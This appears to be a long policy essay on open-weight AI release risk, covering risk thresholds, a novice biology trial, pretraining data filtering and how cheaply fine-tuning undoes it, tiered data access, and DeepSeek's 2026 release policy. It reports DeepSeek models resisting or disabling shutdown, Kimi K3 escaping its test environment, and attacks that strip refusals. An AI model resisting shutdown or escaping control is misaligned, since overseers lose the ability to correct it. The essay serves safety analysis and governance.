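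Companies can also use a rival's behaviour to excuse weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a review of company policies, warns that a company may wrongly believe it can lower its safeguards to match a less careful competitor's without increasing total risk. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using unsafe models, so a second unsafe model can do more damage even if it is no more capable than the first. A company that lowers its standards could also prompt several others to do the same at once.

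Marginal risk is still the right measure for one part of the decision, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if attackers can already download an equally useful one. But if every developer uses this argument, the risks can add up with nobody responsible for the total.

An absolute threshold would eventually stop a series of releases that each add a little risk. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends deciding how much risk is tolerable before measuring what a new model adds. In the example above, a limit of 15% would allow the first five releases but not the sixth, even though it adds no more than the others. Tse and colleagues argue that the warning levels should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still intervene after release. They base these levels on where people will use the model, who might attack, what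 the model would enable attackers to do and how well society could withstand an attack. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes that developers open access in tiers as they demonstrate safety. A rival's earlier release would not be enough to justify another one.

Developers can also compare each release with a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline fixed at the technology of, say, 2023 from one that includes the riskiest AI models already available. Against the fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example is 20 points higher rather than two. The paper's review of company safety policies found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

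Neither remedy works well if only some developers adopt it, because withholding a model does not undo the releases of others. Thresholds therefore need support from most of the leading developers, or from governments. In the meantime, a developer could report the increase over both existing models and a baseline from a fixed year. This would take little extra work, since the developer has already tested its own model and would only need an agreed older result for comparison.

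### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A threshold is useful only if evaluators can tell how close a model is to it, and a test score doesn't directly measure what a person can do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory without human guidance. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

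Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other had internet access and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference was far too small to suggest that AI had made people worse at them.

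AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. In the later tasks, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

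In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result best fits a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit.

The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was not larger. The models gave clear instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

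The AI group had access to o3, the model OpenAI compared with gpt-oss. o3 had beaten experts on most of OpenAI's earlier biology tests, yet beginners with access to it and other leading models did not complete the core tasks more often. This suggests that written tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. It also supports OpenAI's view that a model at about o3's level was not especially dangerous in beginners' hands.

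The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but few people in either group did, which made a real effect easy to miss. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time.

The laboratory also differed from an attacker's situation in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had the equipment and materials ready and did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and make the whole process work. But participants could study only during the sessions, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A motivated person with more time and practice might get much more help from the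 same models.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase for which they cite OpenAI's study. Models, specialised biology tools and people's skill at using them have all improved since the summer of 2025. The trial also tested typical beginners using ordinary models, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill and a large computing budget. Someone with laboratory training could recognise bad advice and ask better questions, so the same model might help them considerably more than it helped the participants. Neither study measured how much an altered open-weight model would help a trained biologist.

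## Evo 2 and Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous data out of training

OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to measure what dangerous capabilities an attacker could bring out of gpt-oss. A developer can also limit such capabilities by removing hazardous material from the data before training the model, a method researchers call data filtering or data exclusion. The published weights then contain less knowledge of that material, and an attacker has to supply what is missing before the model can use it.

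In 2025 Evo 2's developers filtered dangerous data out of the genome model's training set, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on language models. In both cases filtering left the models much weaker on the excluded subjects. The language models also resisted tampering far longer than models with other safeguards. But where researchers have calculated the computing cost of restoring the missing ability, it was less than $100. The protection therefore depends mostly on whether an attacker can get the removed data.

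### Missing knowledge and refusals

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The developer then usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests. This changes the model's answers but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, so people can recover it with a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training. Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge after pretraining, which is called unlearning, but an attacker can usually restore it with a few steps of training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, concluded from such failures that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. If gpt-oss's weights had contained no knowledge of biological threats, removing its refusals would barely have raised its score on OpenAI's long-answer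 test.

Most leading developers, including OpenAI, already do some filtering of their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much filtering contributed to gpt-oss's modest biology scores.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 works on DNA roughly as a language model works on text. It learned to predict the next letter of the genetic code by training on about 9 trillion letters from genomes across all forms of life. The Arc Institute, a US research organisation, developed it with the chip maker Nvidia and several universities, and released it in February 2025. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post about the model's first year, it was the largest fully open biological AI model at its release. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues described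 it in the journal Nature in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They did not want an openly published model to help anyone manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease.

The developers' tests suggested the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 did poorly on prediction tasks about viruses that infect people, and when the developers asked it to generate such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. It remained useful on related subjects that the developers had not excluded. Researchers have used it to help design viruses that attack only bacteria, which might one day treat drug-resistant infections, as Gavi's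 *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains.

Anyone who downloads Evo 2 can train it further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues tested the effect of training it on the kind of material its developers had excluded. Evo 2 became better at predicting similar material it had not yet seen, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The test was not entirely independent, because two of the researchers who ran it had also worked on Evo 2, but they had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own model's safeguard.

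A separate group from the company Scale AI, Princeton University and other institutions similarly found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) that attackers may be able to recover harmful capabilities despite the filtering. Princeton CITP's summary of that work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, adds that the filtered model may still contain some harmful knowledge. If so, the model presumably learned it from the remaining data, and removing the obvious material is not quite enough to keep it out, even before anyone tampers with the weights.

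Neither result shows how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse on the excluded proteins and barely changed their performance on others. The effect was greater in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size on the excluded proteins.

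Further training on the removed data then restored almost all the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time for the largest model. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundred times that cost would be less than $8,000, which a small criminal group could pay.

These figures come from one model design, trained once at each size, and measure how well the models predict properties of proteins. Nobody has a reliable way to convert such scores into the chance that somebody could cause an outbreak. The researchers still thought the result sensitive enough to keep private their models, filtered data and code for further training.

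### Filtering a language model

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research institute), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of text and the others on versions of it without documents on dangerous biology. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the researchers could attribute any difference in knowledge to the data.

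A filter for this purpose has to process hundreds of millions of documents without using much computation. In the first stage, a program searched each document for technical terms from a list. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model separated the flagged documents on dangerous subjects from those on ordinary biology. It used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the main model.

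Because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, they skipped the second stage for the main part of training and dropped every document that the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the total. In the short final phase, they filtered one model's data with the word list alone and another's with both stages.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but that people working on biological weapons would probably know. On the existing test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model had to judge each answer separately.

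The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. Filtering also helped on multiple-choice questions, though less than the best safeguards added after training. Deep Ignorance found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. A developer could therefore leave out one narrow subject for less than 1% of its computing budget and keep the model just as useful to almost everyone who doesn't need that subject.

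### How much tampering the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues next attacked their own models by training them on text about the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps, and often much sooner.

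The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the researchers trained them on harmless encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking, the rival safeguard, quickly stopped working during the same training. It scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects but leaves the knowledge recoverable. This difference matters because companies often retrain open-weight models on their own documents and could accidentally remove a fragile safeguard.

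Maiwald and colleagues calculated that a 10,000-step attack takes close to ten hours on a single advanced chip and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that somebody with the skill and equipment for 100 steps can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. Filtering can therefore stop people who do not know how to train a model, but computing costs alone will not stop those who do.

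An attacker may not need to train the model. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude write questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, then put the passage containing each answer in the models' prompts. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A filtered model that can search the web could find the missing facts and use them in the same way. When OpenAI altered gpt-oss, web search was one of the two main reasons it improved in biology.

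O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model adds little. That is fair for a simple fact but less convincing for a task that requires combining many documents, which a capable model might do much faster than a novice. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it those passages.

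The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because the developer could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and connect the model to that database only for trusted users. Another technique confines the knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can delete that part before publication and keep a full version for approved users.

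### What filtering cannot remove

Filtering seems to work well for precise facts that appear in few documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. When other researchers removed toxic writing from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to be trained on such writing to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this problem affects behaviour but not scientific knowledge.

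By that reasoning, hacking ability would be hard to remove by filtering training data. Mythos Preview became good at finding and exploiting flaws because it was good at software in general, and no developer wants to remove that skill.

O'Brien and colleagues also had another AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with wrong information and added the results to the training data. This did not help either, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because even wrong biology made them better at guessing the answers.

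The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weak for 2025. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions on the original test correctly, and similar-sized models from other developers performed better. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its training data. Only the leading companies can afford to test that directly, so other researchers have studied how the effect of filtering changes as models get larger.

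Rathi and Radford did this with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. All were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the range of sizes let them measure a trend. They removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. They also filtered individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, since a news report may be worth keeping even if one sentence in it is about a disease.

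The largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. Both factors increased with the size of the model. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their results in other sciences hardly changed.

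Filtering words also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After this training, the word-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that filters words can therefore add refusal training as well.

Maiwald and colleagues agree with Rathi and Radford that filtering has a greater effect on larger models, but they got opposite results on how the difficulty of undoing it changes with model size. Restoring the lost ability took less work relative to the original training as Rathi and Radford's language models grew, but more as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models grew. Until somebody explains the difference, it would be rash to assume that filtering a frontier model would make it much harder to tamper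 with.

### Why the removed data must stay hard to get

An attacker who wants to restore the missing ability has to pay for two things:

cost of restoring = cost of the data + cost of the training

The second part costs under $100 in the cases above, but the first varies widely. Most of the relevant data for protein models is public, so Maiwald and colleagues counted it as free.

For language models, O'Brien and colleagues think the data could be the main obstacle for an attacker. Their harmless test material and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that a good collection for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. If the data cost $20,000 and the training $50, the data would make up 99.75% of the attacker's bill, and an attacker who could download the collection would save nearly all of the money.

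Developers add to this problem when they filter, because a filter that works well collects the dangerous documents in one place, and that collection is close to what an attacker would want for further training. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed. A company that filters its data should delete the removed material or guard it carefully, since I expect it would be much easier to steal than a frontier model's weights.

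Anyone who restores the ability can publish the altered weights, so one success can make it available to everyone, as with the removal of refusals. Keeping the data scarce therefore has to stop even the first capable attacker who would share the result.

### Proposals for tiered access

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controlling the most dangerous biological data before AI developers can obtain it. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), called for narrow restrictions on some pathogen data and open access to almost everything else. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that the researchers had endorsed data controls in general, at a biotechnology conference.

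The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it. Each level includes most of the safeguards of the level below it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers nearly all biological data | Anyone | None, though providers may monitor use |
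| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages | Records of use, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Physical login keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to people | Users with approval for a particular purpose | Work inside a secure environment, decoy data that reveals intruders |
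| BDL-4 | Changes that make such viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who pass screening beforehand | Facial recognition, records of where the data came from |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their programs to protected computers and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY, a project in England, already lets researchers study health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained in the environment would also have to stay there, so nobody could publish the model openly.

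Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this would make other open models safer to publish, because attackers would lack the data to retrain them. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for narrow controls. Their models predicted the proteins of a particular group of viruses well only after training on data about that group, and data about other groups did not readily make up for it. Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both the proposal and the experiments, so an independent test would be valuable. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the levels if future models could learn the dangerous traits from data that stays open.

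The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the same idea to the models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It proposes that developers grade biological AI tools by risk and verify who uses the riskier ones. This would protect a model even if the data is public, but only if the developer has not already published the weights.

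### Objections to controlling data

Much of the data is already public and can't be recalled, so Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data. Their proposal therefore does almost nothing to limit what people can add to Evo 2 today, but it could matter for later models if these depend on larger, more detailed datasets that do not yet exist. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, also wants to focus on the very large datasets that researchers will produce in the coming years. She calls it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover more of biology.

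Scientists worry more about delay. US government committees that screen requests for human genetic data can take months, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, discusses how such rules would have affected the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to recognise the outbreak first, and they may need early data from other laboratories to do so. The exception would also come too late if it took a month to approve.

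The secure environments would also be expensive, because training AI models inside them takes a lot of computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Some of the technology is also not ready. They admit that hidden marks in biological data are hard to preserve, and that concealing sensitive data throughout a research project may be impossible.

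But controlled access could make some research easier. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data sits in separate collections that do not work together. A common system with clear rules might give approved researchers more data than they can get now. This benefit would go mainly to people at recognised institutions, and independent researchers or those in poorer countries could be shut out.

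Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to set the rules for classifying data. They do not want to leave these decisions to the scientists who produce the data or the agency that funds them, since both have an interest in the research going ahead. Researchers would classify their data under the board's rules before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Unlike much existing US research oversight, the rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

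An American board would have no authority over laboratories abroad, and a single country publishing the same kind of data would undo much of its work. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that every country with significant biological research would eventually have to adopt similar rules. Governments and companies may also hold large private collections, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on them could do. Tiered access would do little to stop a state from using its own data, but it could keep such data from people who have no laboratory to produce it.

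## DeepSeek's release policy and other rules for open-weight models in 2026

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published rules for deciding whether to release a model's weights and, for the first time, described the conditions under which it would keep them private. A year earlier DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

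The policy is a considerable change for a company that became famous by giving its models away. But DeepSeek judges its own models and records the most important judgement only in internal documents. It also ranks its models against those that rivals have released, so a careless release by another company would loosen DeepSeek's rules.

### Four risks and two channels

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, explains the last two. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying highly influential decision-makers. Loss of control means an AI system drifts from its intended goals and escapes human control. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice singles out almost the same four risks, so DeepSeek may have had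 European as well as Chinese regulators in mind.

In each area, DeepSeek has to find out what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies matter most for loss of control, since a model that could deceive its operators but doesn't is less dangerous than one that does. They matter much less for cyberattacks, where a human attacker intends the harm.

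DeepSeek answers these questions separately for its own website and API and for published weights. According to Exame, DeepSeek wrote that it must usually decide through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it at all. DeepSeek can filter requests and answers on its own service, but the filters do not come with the weights. It therefore has to test every candidate for open release without the filters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

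This can change the result greatly. Suppose a model refuses 60% of dangerous requests and the website's filters stop 95% of the rest. Then 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of dangerous requests succeed on the website. Someone who downloads the model faces only the refusals, so 40% of their dangerous requests succeed.

Even 40% would be too low for a determined attacker, who can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with its private copies of gpt-oss. The reported conditions in DeepSeek's policy don't require the company to do the same, so its tests will understate what attackers can do with the weights.

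### What each tier requires

DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three tiers for each risk area. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with a set of frontier models, which other companies mostly offer only through services they control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the most detailed account of the conditions.

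| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), test without the service's filters, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
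| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show through a red-line analysis that a margin of safety remains, record it internally, and get the ethics committee's approval |

A red line marks a level of risk that the company will not accept. DeepSeek took its red lines from version 2.0 of a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, the safety organisation that also worked with Z.ai. The framework has five red lines across the four areas. Each depends on where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and what the model makes possible. For example, a red line for hacking might cover a model that lets a small criminal group shut down a power grid without expert help.

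The Shanghai AI Laboratory had already assessed models against such red lines, and against lower yellow lines meant as early warnings, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed the one for hacking. Models have become so much better at hacking since July 2025 that the hacking result is no guide to those of late 2026. The results do suggest that the red lines were well above what models could do at the time, so a model can be quite dangerous without crossing one.

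The margin of safety is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all safeguards:

margin of safety = red line − remaining risk

A developer needs a margin because it can only estimate the remaining risk. If the estimate is exactly at the red line, the true risk is about as likely to be above the line as below it.

Neither quantity in this subtraction has an agreed unit. DeepSeek wrote that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Zhidongxi's report listed quantifying the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, looks for a clearly stated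 maximum risk in each area. DeepSeek has a red line in each area, which is better than a general promise to be careful, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It could also keep selling access through its website and API if that channel passes a separate assessment.

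### One model in three tiers

In a made-up example of how the tiers work, DeepSeek has finished a model, X, and scored it from 0 to 100 in each risk area, with higher scores meaning more dangerous abilities.

| Risk area | Model X | Best open-weight model | Frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 48 | 50 | 68 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 57 | 55 | 60 | L2 |
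| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 40 | L1 |

X averages about 52 across the four areas, compared with about 60 for the frontier, so an overall ranking would have put it in L2. Scoring each area separately shows that X is a frontier model for hacking, which puts it in L3. DeepSeek can't publish the weights without the hacking ability they contain, so the L3 rating applies to the whole model.

DeepSeek now carries out a red-line analysis. Suppose the red line is a 10% chance that a criminal group using the model could break into a well-defended hospital. The testers' best estimate for X is 6%, but they have run so few tests that the true figure could be as high as 11%. DeepSeek has to state how uncertain its estimates are, but the reported rules do not specify which figure to compare with the red line. A committee in a hurry could therefore record a margin of four percentage points below the red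 line and publish X, even though a cautious committee would withhold it.

If DeepSeek withholds the weights, it could retrain X without material on hacking. If that lowered the hacking score to 68, X would be in L2, and DeepSeek could publish it under that tier's conditions.

It could also do nothing. Six months later, another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 for hacking, and the frontier has risen to 85. X still scores 72, but it is now in L1 for hacking, so it no longer requires a red-line analysis.

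This follows from the idea of marginal risk, and it leaves the policy open to the same objection that many small increases in risk can add up. DeepSeek partly answers this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But L1 does not require DeepSeek to compare the cumulative risk with a red line.

The choice of tests can also move a model between tiers. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it called the model only "marginally short" of the leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind. Both results place V4-Pro below the frontier, but a slightly better model could be in L3 by DeepSeek's tests and L2 by the government's. A company has a commercial reason to use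 flattering tests in its advertising and less flattering ones in its risk assessments.

DeepSeek also has to choose which frontier models to compare its own with. It cannot easily test the Mythos models itself, because Anthropic gives access only to vetted organisations. If DeepSeek left them out, the policy would be stricter, because its models would reach L3 sooner. If it relied on Anthropic's published scores, L3 would begin at a higher level of ability.

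### Who decides and what outsiders can check

An ethics committee inside DeepSeek oversees the policy and has to approve the release of weights in L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee can also invite outside experts. Members from different teams should notice different problems, but they all work for the company, and some probably built the model or want to sell it.

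刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each model, which would make the promises harder to break unnoticed. A model card describes how the developer built the model and what it is for. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. Outsiders can repeat some of these tests on the published weights, but they cannot check the margin of safety, which DeepSeek only has to record internally.

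DeepSeek also promises to protect its models from theft and unauthorised release. But as reported, the commitment is general and does not specify which attackers the company is trying to stop, whereas Anthropic's standard does.

On 4 December, the day after publication, the news site 观察者网 noticed that DeepSeek had removed the policy from its website. It reported no explanation and relied on copies that users had saved. DeepSeek might have wanted to correct the policy, or it might have reconsidered it. Chinese and foreign press accounts agree on the main terms, so there is little doubt about what the policy contained, but it is less clear whether DeepSeek still considers itself bound by it.

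DeepSeek began using outside evaluators before it published the policy. It paid Concordia AI to assess the August version of V4 Pro and agreed not to revise or block the results, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia found that the model had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, but sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down. The August version was substantially safer than the one from April, though Concordia warned that skilled attackers could remove the improvements from an open-weight model.

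Concordia's freedom to publish makes its results more credible, but Concordia isn't fully independent. It helped write the framework that DeepSeek uses for its red lines, and it has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. Its report came out on 25 November, about three months after the model, so it could warn users and help DeepSeek improve the next version but could not influence the decision to release this one.

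Fangcun AI, another Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without money or special access from DeepSeek. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests that only warned it of the shutdown, but in 2% of tests that explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Fangcun used DeepSeek's API, so the results do not show how the model would behave if an attacker altered its weights.

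### What other Chinese developers removed or withheld

Several competitors had made their models less useful to hackers before DeepSeek published its policy. Ding and Anderson described most of these changes in November 2026.

| Developer | What it removed or withheld | Review or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reduced the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out attacks | The UK's AISI tested the earlier Kimi K3 |
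| Alibaba | Reduced hacking ability and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model | No outside review reported |
| Tencent | Reduced the hacking functions of Hy4 before release | Two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun, assessed Hy4 before Tencent published the weights |
| Z.ai | Withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks | Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems |

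Kimi K3 gave Moonshot reason to change its approach. In an AISI test, the model broke out of its testing environment. It did not go on to attack other companies' websites, as American models had done that summer, but AISI's researchers said it lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot could make its next model safer, but it could not withdraw Kimi K3 because it had published the weights in July.

Alibaba made the clearest break with its earlier practice by not publishing the weights of its flagship. It did openly release a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a TechNode report in early December. Releasing small models and selling access to the largest one is a sensible way to limit danger, because larger models are usually more capable. It is also a sensible way to make money, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone how dangerous Alibaba thought its flagship was.

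Tencent's procedure with Hy4 best fits the idea of pre-release evaluation, since two outside companies examined the model while Tencent could still change or withhold it. Z.ai used its two-week delay to warn organisations that would otherwise have faced attackers using the new model before they had fixed their systems. Two weeks is short compared with the 90 days maintainers normally get to fix a flaw.

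The reports do not show how much ability the developers removed. Tencent may have trained Hy4 to refuse requests for attacks, a change others could easily undo, or it may have left material on attacks out of the training data, which would last longer. Fangcun's founder, Xiaojian Li, thought removing such material struck a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but said that no method could eliminate the risk. A model that still excels at programming and at finding flaws for defenders probably retains much of the ability an attacker needs.

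According to the Actualno article, SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers AI and computer chips, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers in October 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models, had published safety test results.

That percentage probably makes the companies' current practice look worse than it is. It covers models from several years, and developers often publish one model in many sizes and versions. A company that carefully tested its flagship and then released 19 small variants without separate reports would score 5%. A share weighted by downloads would be more informative. The Actualno article also doesn't explain what SemiAnalysis counted as a safety result. Even so, 31 reports from nine companies over several years is very few.

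### Rules in Europe, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of open models are exempt from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Under the Code of Practice, signatories also normally have qualified outsiders test such a model and send the EU's AI Office a report on it by the time of release. European officials can therefore read a developer's reasons for a release, whereas under DeepSeek's policy the crucial margin stays in the company's internal records.

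Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, had signed the code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's list of signatories does not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent or Z.ai. The law still applies to them if they offer such models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance another way. A regulator can fine a company or restrict its business in Europe, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

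The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models as of October 2026, and CAISI tests some of them. The American security policy think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. This would help defenders learn quickly which kinds of attack to expect. Attackers could still get the model, since people would download one as popular as gpt-oss-120b about 300,000 times in those 72 hours.

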